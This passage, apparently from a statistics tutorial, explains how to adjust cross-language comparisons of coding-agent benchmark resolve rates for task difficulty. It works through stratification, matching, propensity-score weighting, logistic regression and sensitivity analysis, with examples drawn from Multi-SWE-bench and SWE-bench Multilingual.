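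The right mix of difficulty levels depends on the question. Java's mix suits a team whose Java work resembles the benchmark's Java tasks, while Python's suits a team moving Python-like work into Java. If nobody has a particular mix in mind, it makes sense to publish the gap at each level so that readers can apply their own weights.

The mix of task difficulties matters just as much for current models. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reported that frontier models solve about 99% of its 642 tasks, 51 of which form a Hard split. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. The gap is 31 points on the Hard split and 2.5 points overall. At the same solve rates, a benchmark with equal numbers of Hard and other tasks would show a gap of nearly 16 points.

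### Where the strata fail

JavaScript has only ten easy tasks. Weighting by Python's difficulty mix gives those ten 38.8% of the total weight, so each one can change JavaScript's standardized rate by 3.9 points. If the agent had resolved one more of them, JavaScript's surviving share would have been about 69% instead of 77%, and if it had resolved one fewer, the share would have been about 85%.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would give an average about as precise:

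$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here *w* is the weight on each task. With Python's mix, the effective sample size is 100 for the 128 Java tasks and 57 for the 356 JavaScript tasks. With JavaScript's mix, Python's 500 tasks have an effective sample size of about 95, because 45 hard tasks carry 68% of the weight. These figures are too high because they treat tasks as independent, when many share a repository.

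The difficulty levels are also too broad. Hard patches average 807 lines in TypeScript and 56 in Python, so a hard TypeScript task is probably a bigger job, but standardization treats the two as equally difficult. Any difference in difficulty within a level stays in the adjusted gap and looks like an effect of the language, so the share of TypeScript's gap that remains after adjustment is probably too high under either mix.

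Narrower levels would reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this trade-off. It compared agents' pull requests separately for each kind of work, which was useful because developers accepted 82% of documentation changes but only 66% of fixes, and fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's work, a larger share than for any other agent. But only six of the 64 resulting comparisons between pairs of agents were statistically significant. In the other 58, the agents may have been equally successful, or there may have been too few pull requests to detect a difference.

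Defining difficulty levels by which tasks models fail would distort a comparison between languages. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* chose its Hard tasks partly this way, which is reasonable for separating strong models from weak ones. But if agents are bad at Go and fail many ordinary Go tasks, those tasks would enter the hard level because of the language. Standardization would then compare them with Python tasks that really are hard, removing the language effect it was meant to isolate.

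Levels based on the task itself avoid this circularity. *SWE-Nexus* sorts its tasks by scope, and the average resolve rate across twelve models in the Claude Code scaffold falls from 55.2% on easy tasks to 20.4% on medium and 7.4% on hard ones. Every model follows the same order, so the tiers track difficulty. The hard tier would still be of little use for comparing languages, because even a language in which every model failed every task would be only 7.4 points below the tier's average.

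No choice of difficulty levels can correct for a difference in how the agent ran. A Stanford site that publishes the pass and fail records for *Multi-SWE-bench* lists the Python runs under OpenHands, the original scaffold, and the runs in other languages under MopenHands, ByteDance's adaptation of it. If MopenHands works less well, that difference contributes to every surviving share in the table above.

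### Matching on several covariates

Fix time is one of several measures, and an analyst may also want tasks to be alike in lines, hunks, files, repository size and kind of work. Stratifying on many covariates at once quickly becomes impractical. These five, with three levels each, make 3⁵ = 243 cells, but SWE-bench Multilingual has about 43 tasks per language, so most cells would have no tasks from at least one of the languages being compared.

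Matching replaces the grid with pairs. For each task in one language, the analyst looks for a similar task in the other, then compares resolve rates across the pairs. Matching methods differ in how they define similarity.

Exact matching pairs tasks only if their covariate values are identical. It suits covariates with a few distinct values, such as the kind of task or whether a patch touches one file or several. It works poorly for line counts, because a 37-line patch may have no 37-line match.

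Coarsened exact matching groups each covariate's values into bands, say 1–4, 5–15, 16–50 and more than 50 changed lines, and matches tasks only if they fall in the same band on every covariate. Like stratification, it is simple but handles values near the band edges poorly. For example, a 15-line patch can match a 5-line one but not a 16-line one.

Nearest-neighbor matching measures the distance between tasks instead. With several covariates, a common choice is

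$$D(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{x_{ik} - x_{jk}}{s_k}\right)^2}$$

where *x* is the value of covariate *k* for each task and *s* is that covariate's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a covariate with large numbers, such as lines of code in the repository, from swamping one with small numbers, such as files touched. Analysts usually take logarithms of sizes first. *VeeReview* (2026), which matched agents' pull requests with human ones, gives the reason: a 60-line change is closer to a 50-line change than a 5,000-line change is to a 4,000-line one. A difference of 1,000 lines means little without knowing what it is 1,000 lines more than.

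A task's nearest neighbor may still be a poor match, so most analysts set a caliper, a maximum distance beyond which a task stays unmatched. They also decide whether a task can appear in more than one pair. Reusing tasks gives closer matches but makes the comparison depend heavily on a few of them. Without reuse, the order of matching matters, because an early pair can use up the only good match for a later task.

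### A rough match between Go and Rust

The Go and Rust results in SWE-bench Multilingual show how these choices affect a comparison. For each project, Khandpur published the median length of the gold patch and the number of tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved in 2025. A proper study would match individual tasks, but project-level data are enough to show the steps.

| Go project | Median lines | Resolved | Closest Rust projects (median lines, resolved) |
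|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | 43 | 3 of 5 | ripgrep (44, 1 of 2) |
| Prometheus | 29 | 3 of 8 | coreutils (24, 2 of 5) |
| Caddy | 16 | 2 of 14 | Nushell (15, 5 of 5); bat (18, 6 of 8); Ruff (14, 2 of 7) |
| Hugo | 4 | 2 of 7 | none within the caliper |
| Gin | 2 | 3 of 8 | none within the caliper |

If the caliper allows one project's median patch length to be at most 25% longer than the other's, Hugo and Gin have no match, because even Tokio, the Rust project with the shortest patches, has a median of seven lines. Dropping Hugo and Gin removes 15 of the 42 Go tasks. The agent resolved 8 of the remaining 27, or 29.6%.

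The closest match for Caddy is Nushell. Weighting each Rust project by the number of Go tasks it stands in for gives a Rust rate of

$$\frac{5 \times 50\% + 8 \times 40\% + 14 \times 100\%}{27} = 73.0\%$$

so the adjusted gap is 43 points, well above the raw gap of 27. But bat and Ruff are almost as close to Caddy as Nushell is. With bat the gap is 30 points, and with Ruff it is 6. Averaging the three gives 27 points, the same as the raw gap.

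The share of the gap that remains after matching can change from about 25% to well over 100% depending on which of three nearly equal partners is chosen. More tasks and projects would make the result more stable. With samples of this size, a matched gap is of little use unless the analyst also shows how it changes under other reasonable matches.

### Propensity scores

With many covariates, even the nearest neighbor tends to be distant on at least one of them. A propensity score reduces them all to a single number. In medicine it is the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. For two languages, it is the probability that a task with given covariates comes from language B rather than A:

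$$e(x) = P(\text{language} = B \mid x)$$

The analyst pools the tasks from both languages and fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts a task's language from its difficulty measures. The model gives each task a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst matches tasks from the two languages that have similar scores. The method works just as well for a descriptive comparison like this one, where nobody assigns tasks to languages as a doctor assigns treatments to patients.

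The method works because, among tasks with the same true score, the covariates have the same distribution in both languages. This balancing property holds for groups of tasks, not for individual pairs. A long patch in one file and a short patch across several files can have equal scores but may differ greatly in difficulty. The property also depends on a good model of the score, so the analyst has to check that the covariates are balanced after matching.

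*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used propensity scores to study coding agents' effects on software projects. It modeled each repository's chance of adopting an agent from its age and six months of past activity, then matched each adopter with up to three other repositories that had similar scores and the same primary language. The models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. Such high AUCs are a warning sign for matching, though they are desirable in most prediction tasks. When the covariates almost always identify a case's group, few cases in the other group resemble it. The study could search up to 10,000 candidate repositories a month for those few, but a benchmark with 43 tasks per language has no comparable pool.

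Some covariates would make the problem worse without measuring difficulty. For example, the number of header files in a patch identifies C and C++ almost perfectly. A propensity model that included it would push the scores toward 0 and 1 and leave no tasks to match, even if the tasks were equally hard.

### Weighting instead of pairing

Inverse-probability weighting uses the same score but keeps every task. To give tasks from language B the same mix as those from A, each B task gets the weight

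$$w(x) = \frac{1 - e(x)}{e(x)}$$

and each A task gets a weight of one. A B task that looks typical of A has a low score and counts for more. To compare both languages on the pooled mix instead, A tasks get 1/(1 − *e*) and B tasks get 1/*e*.

With only one covariate, split into levels, this is the same calculation as direct standardization. In the Java example, 27 of the 221 easy tasks are in Java and 194 are in the other language, so the score for an easy task is 27/221 and each easy Java task gets a weight of 194/27, or 7.19. Each medium Java task gets 261/65, or 4.02, and each hard one 45/36, or 1.25. The agent resolved 13 easy and 15 medium tasks, so its weighted total is 13 × 7.19 + 15 × 4.02 = 153.6 out of a total weight of 500, or 30.7%, as before.

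The weights also show that the JavaScript comparison is weak. An easy JavaScript task gets a weight of 19.4 and a hard one 0.19, so one easy task counts as much as 104 hard ones. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) explains that when two groups barely overlap, very large weights inflate the variance of the estimate and can bias it considerably. Methods that directly require the weights to balance the groups tend to give smaller weights, but they may find no solution when overlap is poor.

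*Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) proposed overlap weights as a remedy. Each task's weight is the probability that it belongs to the other language, so A tasks get *e*(*x*), B tasks get 1 − *e*(*x*), and no weight can exceed one. Tasks that could plausibly have come from either language count most, and the more typical a task is of only one language, the less it counts. With these weights, an easy JavaScript task counts six times as much as a hard one, instead of 104 times.

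For Java and Python, overlap weights give a mix of 25% easy, 54% medium and 21% hard tasks. The adjusted gap is 20.0 points and the surviving share is 66%, both between the two earlier results. For JavaScript and Python, the mix is 8% easy, 61% medium and 31% hard. Each mix is the one at which the two sets of tasks are easiest to compare, but it may not resemble anybody's actual work. Because the mix depends on the pair of languages, an analyst who uses overlap weights to rank seven languages against Python makes each comparison on a different mix.

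### Checking balance and overlap

After matching or weighting, the analyst has to check that the two sets really are alike. The usual check is the standardized mean difference, computed for each covariate:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}$$

Dividing each difference by the typical spread puts files, lines and fix times on one scale. Many analysts want every scaled difference to be below 0.1 in absolute value. Before adjustment, the scaled difference in the share of hard tasks is 0.51 between Python and Java and 1.51 between Python and JavaScript. Standardization brings both to zero because it forces the shares to be equal. It does not guarantee balance on covariates outside the adjustment, such as lines or files, so these are the ones to check.

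*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares whole benchmarks in a similar way. It computes seven indicators from each gold patch, covering how new the code is, how central the changed files are and how widely the changes spread. It then groups benchmarks that differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations or show no significant difference. Computing the same indicators for each language within a benchmark would show which pairs of languages are comparable. The size of the difference is a better test of balance than a lack of statistical significance, because with 40 tasks per language even large differences can fail to reach significance.

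Balanced averages can also hide a lack of overlap. Suppose every Python patch changes 20 lines, while half the Rust patches change 2 and half change 38. Both languages average 20 lines, but no Rust patch is close in size to any Python patch. Plotting each covariate for both languages would show this, as would plotting the propensity scores, which would cluster at opposite ends.

A low effective sample size is another warning sign of poor overlap. In simulations for *Profile Matching for the Generalization and Personalization of Causal Inferences* (2021), it tended to be lower under low overlap than under high overlap for both methods tested, falling from 413 to 194 in one setting. Weighting also left larger imbalances when overlap was low.

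*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) shows how poor overlap can make an estimate unreliable. It compared agents' pull requests with and without a line crediting a co-author, using an estimator that combines inverse-probability weights with a regression model. The covariates included the agent, the kind of task, the size of the change and the activity of the repository. Some agents add the line far more often than others, so the two groups barely overlapped. The researchers tried several cutoffs for dropping pull requests with propensity scores close to 0 or 1. The estimate switched between positive and negative depending on the cutoff, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers concluded that the method couldn't identify a causal effect.

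### What dropping unmatched tasks costs

Most matching methods discard tasks that have no good match in the other language. The remaining pairs are more comparable, but the performance gap between them applies only to the kinds of tasks that exist in both languages.

Suppose an analyst pairs JavaScript and Python tasks within each difficulty level, using each task at most once. Python has enough easy and medium tasks to match all 10 easy and 105 medium JavaScript tasks, but only 45 hard tasks for JavaScript's 241. The other 196 hard JavaScript tasks, 55% of the JavaScript set, drop out. Of the 160 remaining pairs, 28% are hard, compared with 68% of the full JavaScript set and 9% of the full Python set, so the gap measured on the matched pairs does not apply to either full set.

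Reusing Python tasks would keep all 241 hard JavaScript tasks in the comparison, with each hard Python task matched about five times. This would restore JavaScript's own mix of difficulty, but most of the comparison would depend on the 45 hard Python tasks, of which the agent resolved five.

No published study appears to have matched coding-agent tasks across programming languages. The closest studies match pull requests and hold the language fixed. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) asked whether agents' pull requests take longer to merge when they change deployment files, such as build and test scripts, as well as application code. They matched pull requests exactly on the agent, the part of the project, whether the change included tests, and the language group. Within each of these groups, they paired each mixed pull request with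 the application-only one closest in the logarithm of the number of application files, using a caliper of 0.28 standard deviations. They matched the largest pull requests first so that the few suitable partners would not already be paired with smaller ones.

Matching balanced the two groups on size, with a median of six application files in each. But 292 of the 979 mixed pull requests in the larger dataset (30%) had no partner within the caliper, mostly because they were too large. In the matched sample, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for mixed pull requests and 3.5 hours for the others. This result doesn't cover the largest changes, where delays might be longer. In a second dataset, with only 80 pairs, the difference disappeared.

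Even with careful matching, the size of an effect can depend on how the difference is summarized. The medians of the two groups in the larger dataset differ by 13.1 hours, but the median difference within a pair is only 0.84 hours. Both figures are correct, because the difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference within pairs. If three pairs have merge times of 1 and 2 hours, 3 and 17 hours, and 20 and 21 hours, the group medians are 3 and 17 hours, a difference of 14 hours, but the median difference within a pair is 1 hour.

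*VeeReview* lost more. Of the 3,760 agent pull requests in its sample, 2,194 had no eligible human counterpart and another 102 couldn't be measured for size, leaving at most 1,464 (39%). The researchers preferred this loss to uneven matches that would need correcting with weights.

A cross-language study could borrow Soualhi and Suleiman's design, with language as the variable that differs. It would match exactly on agent, scaffold and kind of task, then pair tasks on fix time, files and hunks. The *Multi-SWE-bench* records on the Stanford site would supply the outcomes. They cover 82 combinations of agent and model and 2,078 tasks, but only a third of the possible results exist. Many agents attempted tasks in some languages but not others, so the study would have to limit each comparison to agents that attempted tasks in both languages. There would still be too few Python tasks to pair with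 the hard JavaScript tasks.

Dropping tasks can be informative if the analyst reports what changed. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a Fujitsu system that chooses among eight attempts by a 27-billion-parameter model. The system resolved 74.8% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 32.0% of the 128 Java tasks in *Multi-SWE-bench*, a raw gap of 42.8 points. Of the Java tasks, 38 come from one project, the log-processing tool Logstash, and the system resolved none of them. Without Logstash, its Java rate is 41 of 90, or 45.6%, and the gap is 29.2 points, 68% of the original.

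Whether to exclude Logstash is unclear. Thirty-two of its 38 tasks were not resolved by any other listed system either, which suggests that something about the project or its tests is unusual. The Java runs also had problems that never occurred in Python, such as missing test results after a fix. But removing a project because agents fail on it selects on the outcome and always makes the language look better. Exclusion would be defensible if it rested on evidence independent of the agents' scores, such as a fault in the test setup.

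### Differences that matching cannot see

Matching balances only the covariates that the analyst measured, so matched tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) identified 12 tasks that every agent failed, even though the gold patch changed at most ten lines in a single file. It compared them with 25 tasks that had similar patches and that every agent solved. Matching on lines and files would treat these 37 tasks as interchangeable. If the 12 were in one language and the 25 in another, the matched gap would be 100 percentage points even if language had no effect.

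The missing covariate may be how hard the existing code is to understand. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) used artificial tasks that varied one demand at a time. It found that the number of edits was a poor proxy for difficulty, and that the need to understand code predicted errors on SWE-bench Verified more reliably. Agents struggled, for example, to compare programs whose variables had different names. No standard covariate measures how hard code is to understand, and this difficulty could easily vary between languages because projects differ in naming and in how much context a reader needs.

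Adding covariates can also make a comparison worse. *Kozuchi Agent* reports that the resolve rate fell from 81.7% when the agent's own patch changed one to four lines to 41.7% when it changed more than 100. Matching on that length would be a mistake because an agent may write a long patch when it struggles with an unfamiliar language, and matching would then remove part of the language effect. The length of the gold patch is safer to match on because that patch existed before the agent started.

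In other cases, one extra condition can remove an apparently reliable gap. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, GitHub Copilot's pull requests with a co-author line did 35.4 points better than those without one in the same repositories. Adjusting for the number of commits reduced the difference to 24.1 points, and restricting the comparison to pull requests with more than one commit reduced it to −1.1. Most of the pull requests without the line were single-commit drafts, so the original comparison was between unfinished and finished work. A language gap that remains after matching on patch size could disappear in the same way.

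When a benchmark has no fix-time labels to adjust for, an analyst can still calculate how large a difference in difficulty would explain a gap between languages. SWE-bench Multilingual has no such labels, and GPT 5.5 resolved 61.9% of its Go tasks and 93.0% of its Rust tasks. Suppose the model is equally good at both languages and resolves 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Then 60% of the Go tasks but only 4% of the Rust tasks would have to be hard to produce those rates. That difference is large, but the shares of hard tasks in the Python and JavaScript sets of *Multi-SWE-bench* differ by even more.

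## Regression on patch size, files, repository size and fix time

Matching discards tasks that have no counterpart in the other language, and for JavaScript and Python it would discard more than half of the JavaScript set. Regression keeps every task, but the analyst has to assume a formula for how each difficulty measure affects the chance of success, and any error in that formula can bias the estimated effect of language.

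### The logistic model

A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of success as a sum of terms. For agent *i* and task *j*,

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta_{L(j)} + \gamma_1 \ln(\text{lines}_j) + \gamma_2\,\text{files}_j + \gamma_3 \ln(\text{repository size}_j) + \delta_{T(j)}$$

where *α* is the agent's general level, *β* belongs to the task's language, *δ* belongs to its fix-time level, and the *γ* coefficients give the effects of the other measures. The analyst chooses a baseline language, say Python, and sets its *β* to zero, then does the same for the easy fix-time level. Software finds the coefficients that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Lines and repository size enter as logarithms, so that going from 5 to 10 lines has the same effect as going from 500 to 1,000.

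Go's coefficient is the difference in log-odds between a Go task and a Python task with the same agent, patch length, number of files, repository size and fix time. Log-odds are hard to picture, so it helps to convert the difference to percentage points.

Suppose an agent's term is 3.2. The coefficients are −0.4 for log lines, −0.2 for each file, −0.1 for the log of repository size in thousands of lines, −0.8 for a medium fix time, −2.0 for a hard one, and −0.7 for Go. A medium Python task changes 20 lines in two files of a 150,000-line repository. Its log-odds are

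$$3.2 - 0.4\ln 20 - 0.2 \times 2 - 0.1\ln 150 - 0.8 = 0.30$$

which is a 57.5% chance of success. The same values in Go give −0.40, or 40.1%. The table adds an easy and a hard task from the same repository.

| Task | Lines | Files | Chance in Python (%) | Chance in Go (%) | Gap (points, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 1 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 10 |
| Medium | 20 | 2 | 57.5 | 40.1 | 17 |
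| Hard | 100 | 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

The coefficient is −0.7 in every row, but the gap in points is widest where the outcome is least certain. To get a single figure, the analyst takes one set of tasks, predicts each task's chance of success as if it were in Python and again as if it were in Go, and averages the differences:

$$G_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\hat{p}_j(\text{Python}) - \hat{p}_j(\text{Go})\right]$$

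This is regression standardization, and the result is an average marginal effect. *Inverse probability of treatment weighting with generalized linear outcome models* (2023) notes that this effect applies only to the observed mix of covariates.

If the Python set has 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard tasks, and the Go set has 20 easy, 40 medium and 40 hard tasks, the agent resolves 59.7% of the Python set and 33.5% of the Go set, a raw gap of 26.2 points. The model predicts that the agent would resolve 47.6% of the Python set if those tasks were in Go, so the adjusted gap is 12.1 points, or 46% of the raw gap. Averaging over the Go set instead gives an adjusted gap of 11.0 points, or 42%.

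A coefficient's effect in percentage points also depends on how good the agent is. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models each resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A coefficient of −0.7 lowers a 64.0% chance of success to 46.9%, a loss of 17 points, but lowers an 89.4% chance to 80.7%, a loss of 9 points.

The Java and Python counts from *Multi-SWE-bench* are enough to fit a small version of the model, with fix time as the only covariate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MopenHands, the Java coefficient is −1.07. Averaging the predictions gives a gap of 22.3 points on Python's task mix and 18.6 on Java's, or 74% and 61% of the raw gap. Direct standardization gave 71% and 63%. The results differ slightly because the regression applies the same odds ratio between languages at every fix-time level. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance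 of failure.) A single ratio suits the easy and medium tasks, where Java's odds are both 0.37 times Python's. But the model predicts about one solved hard Java task, and the agent solved none.

### Wrong curves and missing overlap

In the formula, the log-odds of success fall linearly with the log of the line count. The real relationship is probably less simple, since boosted trees predicted success much better than logistic regression in Al-Haque and Johnson's study. The estimated language effect can therefore include differences in difficulty that the linear formula doesn't capture.

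Suppose an agent is equally good at Python and Rust. In both languages, it resolves 80% of tasks with 10-line or 100-line patches and 20% of tasks with 1,000-line patches. Half the Python patches have 10 lines and half have 1,000, while every Rust patch has 100. A straight line fitted to the Python results, with patch size on a log scale, predicts 50% at 100 lines. The agent resolves 80% of the Rust tasks, so the regression wrongly estimates that it is 30 points better at Rust.

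Analysts can let the curve bend by grouping patches into bands by length or by using splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short pieces. They can also check whether predicted and actual resolve rates agree at each patch length in each language. Neither step would help in this example, because all the Rust patches are 100 lines long and Python has none of that length.

A lack of overlap is more dangerous in regression than in matching. Matching leaves tasks with no counterpart in the other language unpaired, which the analyst will notice, whereas regression extrapolates and still produces a coefficient. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, hard patches average 807 lines in TypeScript and 56 in Python. With a coefficient of −0.4 on log lines, that difference lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.4 × ln(807/56) = 1.07, but with −0.2 it lowers them by only 0.53. If few Python patches are near 800 lines,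 the Python data can't show which slope is right at that length, and TypeScript's coefficient shifts by 0.53 depending on which slope is used.

The source of the tasks can also be confounded with language. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks from larger repositories. All the non-Python tasks therefore come from the harder source. Adding a term for source to the regression would help, but the comparison between Python and other languages would then depend on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

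### Why the surviving share changes on the log-odds scale

In the invented Go example, the share of the gap that remains after adjustment depends on the scale, even though the data and model are the same. It is 46% in percentage points and 65% in log-odds, where the raw gap is 1.08 and the Go coefficient has an absolute value of 0.70.

If the Go tasks had exactly the same mix of difficulty as the Python tasks, there would be no confounding, and the gap would be 12.1 points before and after adjustment. But adding the difficulty measures would raise the gap in log-odds from 0.49 to 0.70, a surviving share of 143%.

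Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. When a set mixes easy and hard tasks, many outcomes are nearly certain in either language, so a fixed change in log-odds moves the overall rate less than it would if every task were of medium difficulty. The difference in log-odds between the two languages is therefore smaller for their overall rates than for individual tasks.

*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) shows this with 40 patients. In one group of 20, nine of ten treated patients and five of ten untreated patients die. In the other, five of ten treated patients and one of ten untreated patients die. The odds ratio is 9 in each group but only 5.4 when the groups are combined, even though treatment is balanced between them. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which the odds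 ratio is 10 at every value of a covariate and about 1.6 overall.

*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring confounding by comparing the raw estimate with one from inverse-probability weighting. In the Go example, weighting the Go tasks to match Python's mix reduces the log-odds gap from 1.08 to 0.49, so confounding accounts for 0.59. The regression coefficient is 0.70, which differs from the weighted estimate by 0.21 because of noncollapsibility.

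*Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that noncollapsibility pulls an overall odds ratio toward no effect but never past it, while confounding can reverse the direction. Noncollapsibility therefore can't make a worse language look better. It is mainly a problem when calculating the share of a language gap that remains after adjustment, which is safer to do in percentage points.

### When to include patch length

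Even in percentage points, the adjusted gap can leave out part of the language effect. If Go needs more lines than Python for the same job, and the extra lines make the job harder, then language affects success partly through patch length. Patch length is then a mediator, and adjusting for it removes that part of the effect.

Epidemiologists sort out such cases by drawing arrows from causes to effects. For patch length, the main paths between language and success are:

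- language → success
- language → lines → success
- language ← choice of projects → size of the job → success
- language ← choice of projects → size of the job → lines → success

A language can affect how long a patch needs to be, and this is part of the language's effect on an agent's results. Patch length also depends on which projects a benchmark chose, which introduces confounding because the benchmark may happen to draw larger tasks from Go projects. Adjusting for patch length therefore removes some of the language effect along with some of the confounding.

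In the invented example, suppose the −0.4 coefficient on log lines is a true effect of having more code to write, and the same job takes three times as many lines in Go as in Python. A medium job that takes 20 lines in Python then takes 60 in Go. The extra length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4 × ln 3 = 0.44, which reduces the agent's chance of success in Go from 40.1% to 30.2%. The gap between the two languages on the same job is then 27 points, but holding lines fixed gives an estimate of 17.

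Adjusting for patch length can mislead even if extra lines don't make a job harder, because a Go patch tends to be a smaller job than a Python patch of the same length. Patch length depends on both language and job size, which makes it what epidemiologists call a collider. Including an accurate measure of job size in the regression, such as a good fix-time estimate, removes this bias.

| Question or situation | What to do with patch length |
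|---|---|
| How would the agent do on the same job in another language? | Leave it out and adjust for fix time, or divide lines by the language's typical wordiness |
| How would the agent do if patches were equally long? | Include it, along with fix time |
| The languages need about the same amount of code, as Java, C and Go do in small programs | Include it, since it mostly reflects job size |
| Wordiness is unknown and there are no fix-time labels | Report the gap with and without it |

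The advice in the last row follows *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025), which discusses studies of exercise and health that record obesity only once, at the start. Obesity may be a cause or a result of how much people exercised, so it is sometimes best to report both estimates.

Fix time can be a mediator too. If managing memory by hand makes the same repair take longer in C, the extra time is an effect of the language, and adjusting for fix time removes that effect from the comparison.

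### What the four measures leave out

Patch length, files, repository size and fix time leave out several things that could differ between languages, such as how strict the tests are. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long proposals for large systems, the best agent resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks, while the best rates in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%. But agents passed an average of only 31.7% of the fail-to-pass tests in Python, compared with 48.5% in C/C++ and 46.3% in Rust. Some of this reversal may come from comparing the best agents' resolve rates with average test pass rates, but Python's lead in resolve rate may also partly reflect how hard it is to pass every test in the other languages.

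Tests can also be too lenient. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two audits in which many solved SWE-bench tasks had leaked solutions or weak tests, and removing those tasks cut resolve rates by more than half. If tests in other languages are stricter, some of Python's advantage comes from its more lenient tests.

Building and running code is harder in some languages than in others. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) found that 89.2% of agent-written Python projects ran successfully, compared with 61.9% of JavaScript projects. In Java, 80% of Claude's projects ran, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini and Codex, so build problems also depend on the agent. Benchmarks supply a working environment, which should reduce these differences, but an agent still has to compile its changes and interpret the errors. *SWE-Compass* (2025) suggests that predictable tools and clear errors explain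 its gaps between languages better than coding difficulty does.

Models may also remember popular Python repositories from their training data, which Al-Haque and Johnson warn could have raised their agent's success rate on some tasks. An analyst could add a project's popularity to the regression, or whether the fix predates the model's training data, but these are only rough guides to what a model remembers. A language's share of the training data isn't a reliable guide to performance either. In the *SWE-Trail* experiments, Li and colleagues used a collection of 300 issues, of which nearly a third were in Python and only three in C. Yet their model's largest gain over one of its comparison models was on C, at 12.2 points, though this was measured on only 30 tasks.

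The choice of scaffold can affect solve rates as much as many language differences do. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) ran Qwen3.5 in two scaffolds on the same 7,102 tasks, and SWE-agent solved 47.3% while OpenHands solved 33.2%, a gap of 14 points. Adding a scaffold term to the regression removes only the average difference between scaffolds. It doesn't correct for a scaffold that was built for Python and works less well in other languages, as seems to have happened with MopenHands on TypeScript. Correcting for that requires a separate term for each combination of scaffold and language, and the regression can estimate those terms reliably only if agents have run in several scaffolds on the same tasks.

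The wording of the request also affects resolve rates. When Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark issues to resemble real users' requests, resolve rates fell by 6.4 points on average, though the tasks were unchanged. For bug fixes, stating the desired behavior raised the rate by 8 points. If Rust projects attract more careful bug reports than JavaScript projects, the language term will include some of that benefit. Adding word count to the regression wouldn't correct for this. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), tasks with longer descriptions had lower success rates within the same repository (a correlation of −0.43), probably because larger tasks take more explaining.

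Memorized repositories and Python-first scaffolds both raise Python's score, so if the regression leaves them out, Python's adjusted lead overstates how much better agents handle the language itself. Whether to adjust for them depends on the question. A company with private code doesn't benefit from a model's memory of public projects, but a scaffold that works poorly in the company's language will still affect its results.

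### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Nobody can adjust for a factor without data on it, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be to erase the gap. One common method comes from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) and uses a linear regression of pass or fail, so the language coefficient is a gap in percentage points. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in results that language explains after accounting for the covariates, and let *f*² = *R*²/(1 − *R*²). The robustness value is

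$$RV = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

A missing factor that explains this share of the remaining variation in both language and results could reduce the gap to zero.

GPT 5.5 resolved 26 of 42 Go tasks and 40 of 43 Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Without covariates, language explains 14% of the variation in results, which gives *f*² = 0.162 and a robustness value of 33%. A factor that explains less than 33% of the variation in either language or results can still account for the whole gap if it explains enough of the other. In the earlier example, where 60% of the Go tasks and 4% of the Rust tasks were hard and this accounted for the whole gap, hardness explains 37% of the variation in language and 28% of the remaining variation in results.

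Real factors help show whether such strength is plausible. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the hard label explains 38% of the variation in language between the Python and JavaScript sets, so a difficulty measure can be as closely related to language as this example requires. But it explains only 7% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Python results, partly because few Python tasks are hard. The share of a gap that a missing factor could remove is

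$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{R_Y^2 \,\frac{R_L^2}{1-R_L^2}}$$

where the two *R*² values are the shares it explains of the results (*Y*) and of language (*L*). With 7% and 38%, it could remove about half of the Go–Rust gap and leave roughly 16 points.

Another measure, the E-value, uses risk ratios. Inoue and colleagues give the formula as

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

where *RR* is the ratio of the two rates, with the larger on top. A missing factor would need a risk ratio of at least *E* with both language and the outcome to explain the gap completely. For pass or fail results, the answer depends heavily on which outcome the analyst counts. GPT 5.5 succeeded 1.5 times as often in Rust as in Go, for an E-value of 2.4, but failed 5.5 times as often in Go, for an E-value of 10.4. The robustness value is the same either way.

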